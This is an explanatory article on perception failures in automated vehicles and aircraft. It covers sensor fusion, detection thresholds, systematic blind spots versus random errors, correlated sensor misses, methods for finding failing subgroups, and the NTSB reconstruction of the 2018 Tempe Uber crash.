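# Perception failures in automated vehicles and aircraft: rare objects, lighting, weather, and when a failure becomes an ethical harm

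## How automated vehicles and aircraft detect objects

Automated vehicles and aircraft use software to find people, vehicles, runways and obstacles in data from cameras, lasers and radar. Engineers call this part of the system perception. Developers build most of it by showing a neural network a very large number of labelled examples and adjusting the network until its answers match the labels, rather than by writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like.

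Some of the mistakes perception software makes are scattered, and the next detection, a fraction of a second later, usually corrects them. Others recur with a certain kind of object, light or weather, so the same people or property bear the risk each time. Recurring failures are an engineering problem, and they also raise the moral question of whether they wrong the people exposed to them. The answer depends a good deal on how detection works and on who, if anyone, is watching when it fails.

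### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from apparent size, perspective or a second camera's view. A camera does capture detail, such as the colour of a traffic light or the difference between a person and a post.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, so a pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. Thousands of pulses produce a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of measured positions without colour. Radar works in much the same way with radio waves. Their frequency shifts when they bounce off something moving, so radar measures speed directly as well as distance, but its picture is coarse. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of cameras, lidar and radar, only cameras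 register colour, only radar does well in fog, and lidar costs the most.

The number of sensors varies widely between vehicles. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, fits its newest system with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, whose overlapping views reach up to 500 metres according to Waymo (2024). The company combines them because lidar and radar can compensate when a camera's view is limited, according to Waymo (2026). Ordinary cars have far fewer sensors. The production cars that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tested while preparing its 2024 emergency-braking rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, had either a camera alone or a camera and a radar.

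### From data to boxes

To train a detector, people first draw a labelled rectangle around every pedestrian, car and bicycle in a large set of images. The network predicts where the rectangles are, and a training procedure measures the error and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it. The procedure repeats this over the whole set many times. The developers then stop changing the numbers and use the network to detect objects in unlabelled images.

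An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1. *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (Sali, Meribout and colleagues, 2025) describes how YOLO ("you only look once"), a widely used family of detectors, produces this list. YOLO divides the image into a grid, proposes boxes for each cell with a probability for each class, and keeps the boxes that score above a set value. Older two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out regions likely to contain an object and then classify each region, which takes longer but has usually been more accurate. Most detectors of both designs do worse on small objects, because a distant person may cover only a few pixels. Detectors that use lidar data output the same kind of list, but with three-dimensional boxes.

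The detector chooses each label from a fixed list. If an object is not on the list, the detector labels it as something similar or draws no box around it. A confidence score of 0.9 for a pedestrian can be read as a 90% chance that a pedestrian is there, but only if the developers have checked the scores against real outcomes and corrected them.

### Early and late fusion

With several sensors, the system has to combine their data into one picture, which engineers call sensor fusion. The designs differ in when the combining happens. Wei and colleagues write this out formally. Let D₁, D₂ and so on be the raw data from each sensor, and Z the final result. Three operations lead from one to the other: E extracts features (the network's internal summary of the data), H turns features into detections, and G merges. The designs apply them in different orders:

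- Early fusion: Z = H(E(G(D₁, D₂, …)))
- Intermediate fusion: Z = H(G(E(D₁), E(D₂), …))
- Late fusion: Z = G(H(E(D₁)), H(E(D₂)), …)

In early fusion, the software might project lidar points onto the camera image and run one detector on the result. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) points out that this keeps all the raw information, but *MLF-4DRCNet* (2025) notes that early fusion is sensitive to the calibration between sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the system merges the finished lists of objects, so if one sensor fails, the system still has detections from the other. But both detectors may miss a person who shows up only faintly in the camera image and the point cloud, when a single detector using both inputs might have found them. Intermediate fusion is now the most common choice.

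Late fusion also needs a rule for when the detectors disagree. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss one pedestrian in ten, independently of each other. If the car brakes when either detects a person, it fails to brake for only 1 pedestrian in 100. If it brakes only when both detect a person, it fails to brake for 19 in 100 (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), but it also brakes less often when no one is there. The 1-in-100 figure is optimistic, because fog, for example, degrades cameras and lidar together.

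### One pedestrian, step by step

A woman steps out from between parked cars, 40 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 48 km/h. It is daytime and the road is dry.

A vehicle's camera receives light from a pedestrian's coat, and its lidar receives a few dozen laser pulses reflected from her upper body. In the first frame, a car bonnet hides her legs, and the detector labels her a pedestrian with a score of 0.35. The system ignores scores below 0.5, so it does not respond to her. A tenth of a second later, she is in full view and her score rises to 0.8, above the threshold. The scores and timings in this example are invented but realistic.

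A tracker then links boxes from successive frames that seem to belong to the same object and estimates the object's speed and direction from how they move. Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections before they treat an object as real, which filters out false detections that appear in only one frame. They also keep an established track through a missed frame or two, so the system can recover from scattered misses, but they cannot track an object that the detector never finds.

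The prediction software uses the pedestrian's tracked movement to estimate that, at walking pace, she will be in the car's lane in about a second. The planning software compares her likely path with the car's and applies the brakes.

Whether this is soon enough is a matter of arithmetic. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, give the formula for a car approaching a stop sign, and it serves equally well for a person. With speed s in km/h, reaction time r in seconds and road friction f, the stopping distance in metres is

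s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

With a one-second reaction time, the car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and about 51 on wet (f = 0.25). On the dry road it has 14 metres to spare, which it covers in roughly one second at this speed. A low first score, a tracker that is slow to confirm her or a missed frame can therefore delay braking by only about a second before the car can no longer stop in time. On the wet road, by the same formula, the car would still be doing about 26 km/h when it reached her, even with perfect detection from the first frame.

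### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Comparing a detector's boxes with the objects actually present gives three counts. A true positive (TP) is a real object that the detector found. A false negative (FN), or miss, is a real object that it did not find. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a detection where no such object exists. The miss rate is the share of real objects missed, FN / (TP + FN). Research papers more often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and precision, the share of detections that are correct. Sali and colleagues argue that recall should count for more than precision in detecting pedestrians. True negatives can't be usefully counted, because an empty street has no definite number of places where the detector was right to find no pedestrian.

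All these figures depend on the confidence threshold, the score a detection must reach before the system acts on it. Here is an invented test drive past 200 pedestrians, with the same detector throughout and only the threshold changed:

| Threshold | Found (TP) | Missed (FN) | False alarms (FP) | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 194 | 6 | 90 | 3% | 68% |
| 0.4 | 186 | 14 | 30 | 7% | 86% |
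| 0.6 | 172 | 28 | 9 | 14% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 140 | 60 | 2 | 30% | 99% |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 removes nearly all the false alarms but multiplies the misses by ten. No setting eliminates both. A better detector improves the results at every threshold, but someone still has to choose one, and a miss rate reported without its threshold is of little use.

A car with the lowest detection threshold would react to more phantoms, and braking hard for them can cause rear-end crashes and make drivers stop trusting the car. During the US rulemaking, carmakers objected to a requirement that cars avoid all contact with the test dummy, arguing that it would make systems brake too early, when no crash was imminent. NHTSA replied that well-designed systems would not do this, and kept the requirement. It also kept two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate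 of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two stopped cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. The agency concedes that these tests are a bare minimum.

In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 2029 to 2031 and asked for data on false-positive braking, among other things (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). In the agency's preliminary tests, 2025 vehicle models still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

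### Whose job it is to notice a miss

The same miss can be harmless in one system and fatal in another, depending on who stands behind the software.

With automatic emergency braking, a human drives and the system brakes only if the driver has not braked, or has not braked hard enough. The US rule will require it to work for pedestrians at speeds up to 73 km/h. Although the driver is supposed to notice when the system misses someone, the system matters most when the driver has already failed to notice the pedestrian, so nobody is left to brake if the software misses her too.

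With supervised driver assistance, the car steers, accelerates and brakes continuously while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. The driver doesn't see which objects the car has detected, and may learn that it missed one only because it isn't slowing down. In the example above, a driver who waits one second for the car to react has used up the whole margin.

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, and its remote staff do less than people might assume. J3016, the engineering standard that defines the vocabulary of driving automation, describes remote assistance as advice given when the automated system "encounters a situation it cannot manage", as quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). In remote monitoring, by contrast, a person watches the vehicle's behaviour in real time, as *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*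 (2025) explains. Waymo's staff give assistance. The company said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", and that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles, though not all of those vehicles will be on the road at once.

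Remote assistance suits a car that can detect that it is stuck. If a car has not detected a pedestrian, nothing triggers a request for help. Senator Markey's office (2026), after questioning seven US operators, argued that fully driverless vehicles need far more rigorous remote-assistance safeguards than vehicles with a human backup driver. Such safeguards may well be needed for blocked junctions and confusing roadworks, but they would do little to protect an undetected pedestrian a second or two ahead of the car.

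Aircraft have to detect objects at longer distances than road vehicles do, and their backup systems are more varied. A camera-based landing system finds the runway in the image and uses its shape to work out where the aircraft is relative to the touchdown point. Misplacing the runway may be as dangerous as missing it, since a slight error in the box drawn around the runway puts the aircraft off course. If there is a pilot, they check the result against the other instruments and the view outside, and can break off the approach. Without a pilot, other equipment, such as satellite positioning, has to provide the check.

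Airborne traffic detection systems detect other aircraft, especially those that do not broadcast their position. A light aircraft with a ten-metre wingspan, seen head-on from two kilometres, appears a little over half as wide as the full Moon. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, it is twenty seconds away. A pilot on board is also supposed to keep a lookout, but an uncrewed aircraft has to rely on its sensors and on the other pilot seeing it.

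Delivery drones usually fly out of their operator's sight, and one remote supervisor may monitor several. Near the ground, the drone's software has to check the drop point for people, animals and wires. The supervisor can respond to a warning, but the software won't issue one if it has missed a child in the garden. The people under the drone are then best placed to notice the problem.

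## How a systematic blind spot differs from an ordinary detection error

An ordinary detection error is a miss or false alarm that is not linked to any describable condition and usually disappears at the next observation, as when a detector loses a cyclist for one frame and finds him in the next. A systematic blind spot is a failure that recurs whenever a describable kind of object, appearance or viewing condition is present, as when a detector misses most bicycles that are half hidden behind a person.

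"Whenever" means here that the failure is much likelier each time the condition turns up, not that it is certain. Researchers call the affected subgroup an error slice or weak slice, and they put a number on it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give the traditional version, in which a subgroup S is an error slice if

average error within S − average error overall > τ

The tester picks the margin τ. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) use a threshold of 1.5 times the overall error rate in most of their experiments. They also point out that the inequality alone is too easy to satisfy. A tester could put every error into one group and get an error rate of 100% without learning anything new. The group must therefore be described by something other than the errors, so that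 a tester can tell whether a pedestrian belongs to it without knowing whether the detector missed her.

A blind spot is more dangerous than its share of all errors suggests, because it depends on a condition that usually lasts longer than one frame and may affect several sensors. Every vehicle with the same software also has the same weakness.

### Missed in one frame, missed in ten

Suppose a detector processes ten frames of each pedestrian and misses the pedestrian in one frame in ten. If the misses are independent, it misses the pedestrian in all ten frames with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion encounters. Now suppose that in 1% of encounters some condition raises the miss rate to 0.95 per frame for the whole encounter. In those encounters, the detector misses all ten frames with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. That adds up to about 6 in 1,000 of all encounters, sixty million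 times the rate when misses are independent.

| | All encounters alike | 1% with a persistent condition |
|---|---|---|
| Average frame miss rate | 10% | 10.9% |
| Missed in 10 frames out of 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 6 in 1,000 |
| Missed in 14 frames out of 14 | 1 in 100 trillion | 5 in 1,000 |

A tester who looked only at the average frame miss rate would hardly notice the change. The last row matches a case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) in which a car approaches a stopped car. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Independent errors would almost never produce such a long run of misses.

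In simulations of one car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that detecting the lead car in more frames prevented more collisions only up to about 75% of frames. The length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) takes the view that a sensor that identifies an object in 59 frames out of 60 hasn't failed if the missed frame has no effect on safety. That seems right for one object. But across 60 pedestrians, the same average detection rate could also result from detecting 59 of them in every frame and never detecting the other.

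Some standard checks catch ordinary detection errors but not systematic blind spots. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes detectors that drop an object between nearly identical frames, and a system that catches such misses by comparing each frame with a tracker's estimate, or the left camera's view with the right's. Both comparisons detect only inconsistencies, so neither raises an alarm when a detector misses someone in every frame and in both cameras.

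A safety argument must derive the rate of dangerous error sequences from the error rate for single frames, and no single formula works for all conditions. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a separate formula for each condition, because a cause such as rain can produce errors in many consecutive frames.

### Two sensors and a shared cause

If two sensors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in 1 encounter out of 10,000. If a tenth of each sensor's misses instead come from a cause that affects both at once, that cause alone produces a joint miss in 1 encounter out of 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01). The remaining misses can still coincide by chance (0.009 × 0.009), which brings the total to about 1 in 900. Engineers call joint misses from a shared cause common-cause failures. In this example, the shared cause makes joint misses about eleven times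 as frequent, even though each sensor still misses 1% of pedestrians.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, give the general approximation for two sensors with the same small miss rate p:

joint miss rate ≈ ρp + p²

where ρ is the correlation between the two sensors' failures, from 0 (none) to 1 (they always fail together). Halving p cuts the second term to a quarter but only halves the first. Better sensors therefore help less than one might hope unless the shared cause goes too.

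*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed the same object 2.9% of the time. They did so 5.2% of the time, which gives a correlation ρ of about 0.16. This excess over independence is more useful than the individual miss rates, which don't represent a commercial system because they come from single research detectors and count a badly placed box as a miss. The study doesn't show whether weather or darkness caused the excess, because it analysed only properties of each object, such as its distance, size and visibility.

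*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that camera and lidar errors are close enough to independent. It says that fog, heavy rain and snow impair both sensors, but make the camera miss objects and the lidar detect ghosts, which are false objects caused by particles in the air. If misses and ghosts are counted separately, the errors should remain approximately independent. The distinction is a good one, but Cao and colleagues counted only misses and still found 1.8 times as many joint misses as independence predicts. A safety argument could perhaps tolerate a factor of 1.8, but if each sensor missed only 1% of objects, the same correlation of 0.16 would make joint misses 17 times as frequent as independence predicts. Whether the correlation stays that high as detectors improve is an open question.

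Networks that use different sensors may still have learned the same weaknesses. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify images of handwritten letters and everyday objects. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors correlated at a little over 0.7. Using separate training images lowered the correlation to 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for objects, while using a different network design changed it very little. At a correlation of 0.6, two networks that each miss 1% would both miss about 1 in 165. Training could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks less accurate. These were toy experiments with networks far smaller than those in cars, but they suggest that adding a second network from another supplier may achieve little if both suppliers trained on similar data.

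Independence between two subsystems is also hard to prove. By the same paper's calculation, showing that their correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, which redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

A system can also guard against correlated errors by keeping a set of possible states of the world instead of a single best guess. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tests such a method when a hidden event corrupts several readings at once but the method still treats them as independent. The method's stated confidence that the set contained the true state stayed within 4.4 percentage points of the actual rate, but the set grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size. With a larger set, a car would probably slow down more often for things that aren't there.

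### The same fault in every vehicle

A human driver who never looks for cyclists endangers the cyclists on her own routes. Cars in an automated fleet run copies of the same trained network, so they all share its blind spots.

A blind spot that affects 1 pedestrian in 100,000 would come up about once every hundred days for a car that passes 1,000 pedestrians a day (both pedestrian figures are invented). A fleet of 3,000 such cars, about the size of Waymo's, would encounter it 30 times a day, or about 11,000 times a year. A developer who tested ten cars for a month before launch would have encountered it about three times and might easily have attributed those misses to chance. Using the same software in every car also has an advantage, since a single update can remove the fault from all of them.

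Separate fleets may share blind spots too. The detectors that Vassilev and colleagues compared differed in design, but fog and low sun reduced their performance most. All were trained on the same public image dataset, which may partly explain this, though fog obscures any camera's view.

### What averages hide and what zero misses prove

A subgroup that makes up 1% of a test can add at most one percentage point to the overall miss rate, even if the detector misses every member. In an example from outside driving, Gannamaneni and colleagues tested whether a widely used image classifier would recognise a person in each of 202,599 celebrity portraits. It was right 94.4% of the time overall, but wrong 69% of the time for the 2,947 women wearing hats, probably because it took the hat for the main subject of the picture. Those women account for only one percentage point of the overall error rate,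 so nobody would guess the problem from the overall accuracy.

A test without any misses only puts an upper bound on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n encounters in a row without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out every value of p for which that chance is below 5%, which gives an upper bound of −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 300 pedestrians and no misses, the miss rate could therefore still be 1%. Fatal accidents are much rarer, so bounding their rate takes far more data. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate at least 250 million kilometres of human driving per fatal accident in Germany in 2019, so an automated fleet would need to drive about 750 million kilometres without one to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

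The 1% bound on the miss rate holds only for separate encounters and for the mix of people in the test. Three hundred frames of one pedestrian don't count as 300 trials, because whatever hides her in one frame probably hides her in the next. And if 1 pedestrian in 100 uses a wheelchair, 300 encounters will include about three wheelchair users. Even if the system detects all three, it could still miss up to 63% of wheelchair users in general, at the same 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes either 30,000 ordinary encounters or a test that deliberately recruits 300 wheelchair users.

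### Finding failing subgroups automatically

Testers have to think of a group, such as wheelchair users, before they can recruit people from it. Several research groups have tried to automate the search for conditions that nobody has thought of.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find blind spots without a list of conditions to check. The algorithm links each test image to the images that most resemble it, according to a separately trained network. It then looks for a set of images, limited in size, that has both high error and many links among its members. For a detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, it picked out a set in which average precision for pedestrians (a score that combines precision and recall over all thresholds) was 53.8%, against 71.4% overall. The images sampled from this set were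 night scenes, while the images with the highest error showed no common pattern. Darkness is expected to make detection harder, but the algorithm found this weakness without any labels for day or night.

Gannamaneni and colleagues start instead from a list of conditions that safety engineers care about, such as age, clothing and occlusion. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels each pedestrian, and a search then checks the conditions singly and in pairs. After the researchers removed the pedestrians who appeared smallest in the images, another detector trained on BDD100K missed about 22% of partly hidden pedestrians whose images were sharp, against 5.7% of pedestrians overall. The 22% is uncertain because it includes a statistical correction for CLIP's labeling mistakes, and in a sample checked by hand, the label "not blurred" was right only about half the time. The method also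 can't find a condition missing from the list.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to generate candidate conditions in ordinary phrases, such as a dumpster that looks like a truck. A second model scored how well each object in the test images fit the phrase, and they kept a phrase only if errors became more frequent as the fit got closer. This produced 102 descriptions. About 74% of them matched failure patterns that human experts had identified, and together the descriptions covered 90% of the experts' patterns. An earlier method, which combines simple tags, produced 3,666 subgroups, of which 36% matched the experts' patterns and which together covered 71% of them. But the researchers used a language model to identify matches, and they had removed every error outside the experts' patterns from the test data, so results on unfiltered data would probably be worse.

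In 2026, Cao and colleagues extracted 247 rules for the combinations of conditions under which their camera and lidar detectors succeed or fail. For distant pedestrians who return few laser points, both detectors failed 82% of the time. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and trains a second model by trial and error to ask questions they get wrong. It takes people out of the search because their own biases limit which failures they look for.

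All of these methods depend on the test data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistics may not reveal a failure that rarely appears in the data. If no wheelchair appears in the test images, searching them will not reveal a problem with detecting wheelchairs.

### Broken sensors, attacks and planning errors

A missed pedestrian affects the planning software in much the same way whatever caused the miss. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) therefore corrupts the information that passes from perception to control without modelling the cause of the error. In 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction, missed detections significantly raised the odds of a collision. But the cause still determines what a regulator or an engineer should do next.

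Broken equipment affects only the car it is in. Nascimento and colleagues divide such faults into permanent ones (a processor damaged by overheating), transient ones (a single corrupted bit) and intermittent ones (a lidar with an unstable connection that fails at certain temperatures). The lidar fault looks like a blind spot because it recurs under a describable condition. To tell the two apart, engineers can send a car with working equipment and the same software past the same scene. If it detects a pedestrian that the first car missed, the first car's equipment is at fault.

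Simultaneous failure of several sensors doesn't show whether an error is a systematic blind spot or an ordinary detection error. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that when the calibration between sensors is off, their measurements no longer line up, although each sensor still appears healthy. Frozen or delayed frames can also corrupt the data before fusion.

In an attack, someone deliberately creates the condition that causes the failure, for instance by firing laser pulses at a lidar to produce false echoes. Many attacks exploit an existing weakness. If a certain pattern on a jacket hides its wearer from the detector, that is a blind spot whether or not the wearer intended to hide.

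Planning errors are the easiest to separate, at least if the car keeps a log. If the log shows that the car detected the pedestrian in roughly the right place and early enough to react, but drove at her anyway, the perception system worked.

### Borderline cases

Every detector fails at some distance. Cao and colleagues' two detectors both missed 58% of objects more than 50 metres away, yet the description "very distant cars" failed Zhang and colleagues' test, because errors did not rise consistently with how well a car matched it. Whether distance amounts to a blind spot depends on when the car has to react. By Vassilev and colleagues' formula, a car needs 26 metres to stop on a dry road at 48 km/h and about 126 metres at 130 km/h. A car that misses a pedestrian at 60 metres but detects her at 50 can therefore still stop in time in town, but not on a motorway. So it makes sense to define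 a blind spot over the whole encounter, up to the last moment when braking would help.

Failing to detect a person completely hidden behind a parked van is not a detection error, because no light from that person reaches the sensors. The car can only allow for people it cannot see by slowing down. Failing to detect a partly hidden person does count as a detection error. Human drivers also miss partly hidden people, which may matter for blame but does not affect whether the detector has a blind spot.

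Sometimes a system registers an object but fails to recognise it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compares models' answers about road scenes with what simple classifiers could extract from the models' internal states. In some cases a model gave a wrong answer even though the correct information was present, which the paper calls a cognitive failure rather than a perceptual one. In the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the test car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but its software kept changing its classification of her. Such a failure is a blind spot if it recurs under a describable condition, because the definition depends on what the system reports, not on how far the information got inside it. The repair may be different, however, because a better image encoder won't help a model that already has the information and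 misuses it.

### The objection that every error is systematic

One objection to this distinction is that any error looks systematic if it is described narrowly enough. If a detector misses a woman in a green coat, at dusk, beside the third lamp post on a wet street, and she is the only person who fits that description, its miss rate for that group is 100%. The objection also has some technical basis, because a trained network generally gives the same answer to the same image, so replaying the recording reproduces the miss.

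A description of a systematic blind spot must predict misses other than the ones used to write it. The tester fixes the description, collects new pedestrians who fit it, and checks whether the detector misses them more often than other pedestrians. A description that fits only one woman by a lamp post fails this test because there are no new cases to collect. If the tester shortens it to "people in dark coats at dusk", there will be plenty of new cases, and the claim may turn out to be false.

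An example in *VISLIX* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring a detector's errors, shows how easily this step is skipped. An expert suspected that snow was causing errors, searched for cars in snowy weather and adjusted a slider until the group contained 8 missed cars and 5 false alarms. The reported recall of 0.27 implies that the group contained only 11 real cars. Even if those cars had been a random sample, the miss rate could lie anywhere between 39% and 94%. They were not a random sample, because the expert set the group's limits while looking at the errors. Snow may well be a blind spot of that detector, but 11 cars chosen this way can't show it.

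Larger searches make this problem worse. If none of the 3,666 tag combinations in Zhang and colleagues' comparison had any real connection with errors, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 183 of them. One version of their method remained stable under a statistical correction for multiple testing. To check one finding, that a detector struggled with bicycles partly hidden by a person, they also retrained a detector with extra weight on such images. Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, while retraining on all bicycle images equally raised it only to 28.6%. The larger improvement would be unlikely if the description had fitted the old errors by accident.

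The objection is partly right, because errors that look scattered today may share a cause that nobody has yet described, and some discovery methods return clusters of failures without any description. The definition therefore requires that the condition can be described, not that someone has already described it. A developer who calls an error ordinary may have to withdraw that label if a better search or more data reveals a pattern.

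## Rare objects and unfamiliar situations

Detectors have many blind spots because some kinds of object were rare or absent in their training data. Cars, lorries and pedestrians make up nearly everything a vehicle encounters on the road. The rest, which engineers call the long tail, consists of many different things that each appear only occasionally, such as a mattress, a loose horse or a man carrying a door.

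### Why detectors fail on what they seldom saw

Training reduces the network's average error over all labelled objects, so each kind of object counts in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose a training set contains a million labelled objects, and 100 of them are people pushing loaded bicycles. The network's error averages 5 on the loaded bicycles and 0.1 on everything else (these numbers are invented). The bicycles add 500 to the total error, and the other objects add about 100,000. Cutting the error on the other objects by 1% lowers the total by about 1,000, twice as much as getting every loaded bicycle right.

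Training on common classes also lowers the scores of rare ones, because each labelled car raises the "car" score at that spot and lowers the scores of the other classes. If a class has 100 examples in a million, training raises its score 100 times and lowers it nearly a million times, so even a clear example may score below the confidence threshold. Developers can give rare examples extra weight, as Zhang and colleagues did with half-hidden bicycles. But if the 100 examples show the same few people filmed on one afternoon, the network mostly memorises those people.

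Detectors do worse on objects outside their fixed list of classes. Those that Vassilev and colleagues compared had all been trained on COCO, a public photo collection with 80 classes, which include buses, bicycles and stop signs but not wheelchairs, pushchairs or traffic cones. During training, any part of an image without a labelled box counts as background. If some of those images show an unlabelled mattress in the road, the network learns to ignore mattresses. Any weak response that remains may then fall below a score threshold, which is a common kind of rule. Vassilev and colleagues set every score below 0.20 to zero, so a mattress with a score of 0.19 would produce the same output as an empty road.

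Lidar and radar can detect a solid object without identifying it, so some systems have a catch-all class for unknown objects. This lets them represent the object, but their software still predicts movement by class. It predicts that cars will follow lanes and pedestrians will cross at crossings, but has no such pattern to apply to an unknown object.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 72 km/h, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

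| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
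| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The car had time to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 110 metres away when radar first detected her. Vassilev and colleagues' formula gives a stopping distance of about 47 metres at that speed on dry asphalt, including a one-second reaction time. The car did not get that close until about 2.5 seconds before impact, so an ordinary stop would have been enough for roughly three seconds after that first detection. It was dark, but the road had street lighting, and the car reported no sensor faults and kept detecting her until the crash.

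But each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A new object has no measured speed, so the software predicted that she would stay where she was. She was walking steadily towards the car's lane the whole time, and a tracker that ignored the labels could have detected this from a few successive positions.

Even when the software kept one label long enough to build up some tracking history, it combined that history with a goal typical of the labeled class. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane normally travel along it, so the software repeatedly predicted that she would continue up the lane beside the car. Keeping her tracking history might not have been enough if the assumed goal outweighed it.

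The software never labelled her a pedestrian, though that label might have helped. The NTSB attributes the missing label to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalkers. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that one would cross mid-block only from measured movement, and only while it continued to label the person a pedestrian.

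The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Uber had capped automated braking at 7 m/s², and the car needed about 27 metres to stop at that rate. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, and the operator got no warning when the pause began. When the pause ended, a collision was still unavoidable within the braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h instead of 63. This estimate assumes that the brakes reach full force at once, but Uber had also limited how quickly braking could increase.

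The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of software with known limitations.

Vassilev and colleagues write that the only known way to make up for a network's weakness with unfamiliar objects is to train it on data representing every possible road condition, which they consider very hard. The changes Uber made to its software after the Tempe crash suggest that this is too pessimistic. The software now keeps an object's history when its label changes, and brakes as hard as allowed even when it can't avoid a collision. Neither change requires new training images. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking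 more than four seconds before impact. That is encouraging, but the result comes from the case that prompted the changes, so it is weaker evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

### Missed, mislabelled or misunderstood

A system can fail to detect an object, as with the mattress it treats as background. It can detect an object but mislabel it, as in Tempe. Or it can detect and label an object correctly but fail to work out how a driver should respond to it. These failures need different repairs, though news reports tend to describe all three as the car "not seeing" something. More training images may help with a missed mattress, but they won't help a car that recognises a flooded road and drives on.

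In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads its cars might detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Manufacturers sometimes leave the type of failure open. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also from NHTSA, Waymo attributes its recall over motorway construction zones to wrong priorities "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

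### Stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop and wait. Vassilev and colleagues mention these buses as a reason to test stop-sign detection, since a sign that appears suddenly is not on any stored map.

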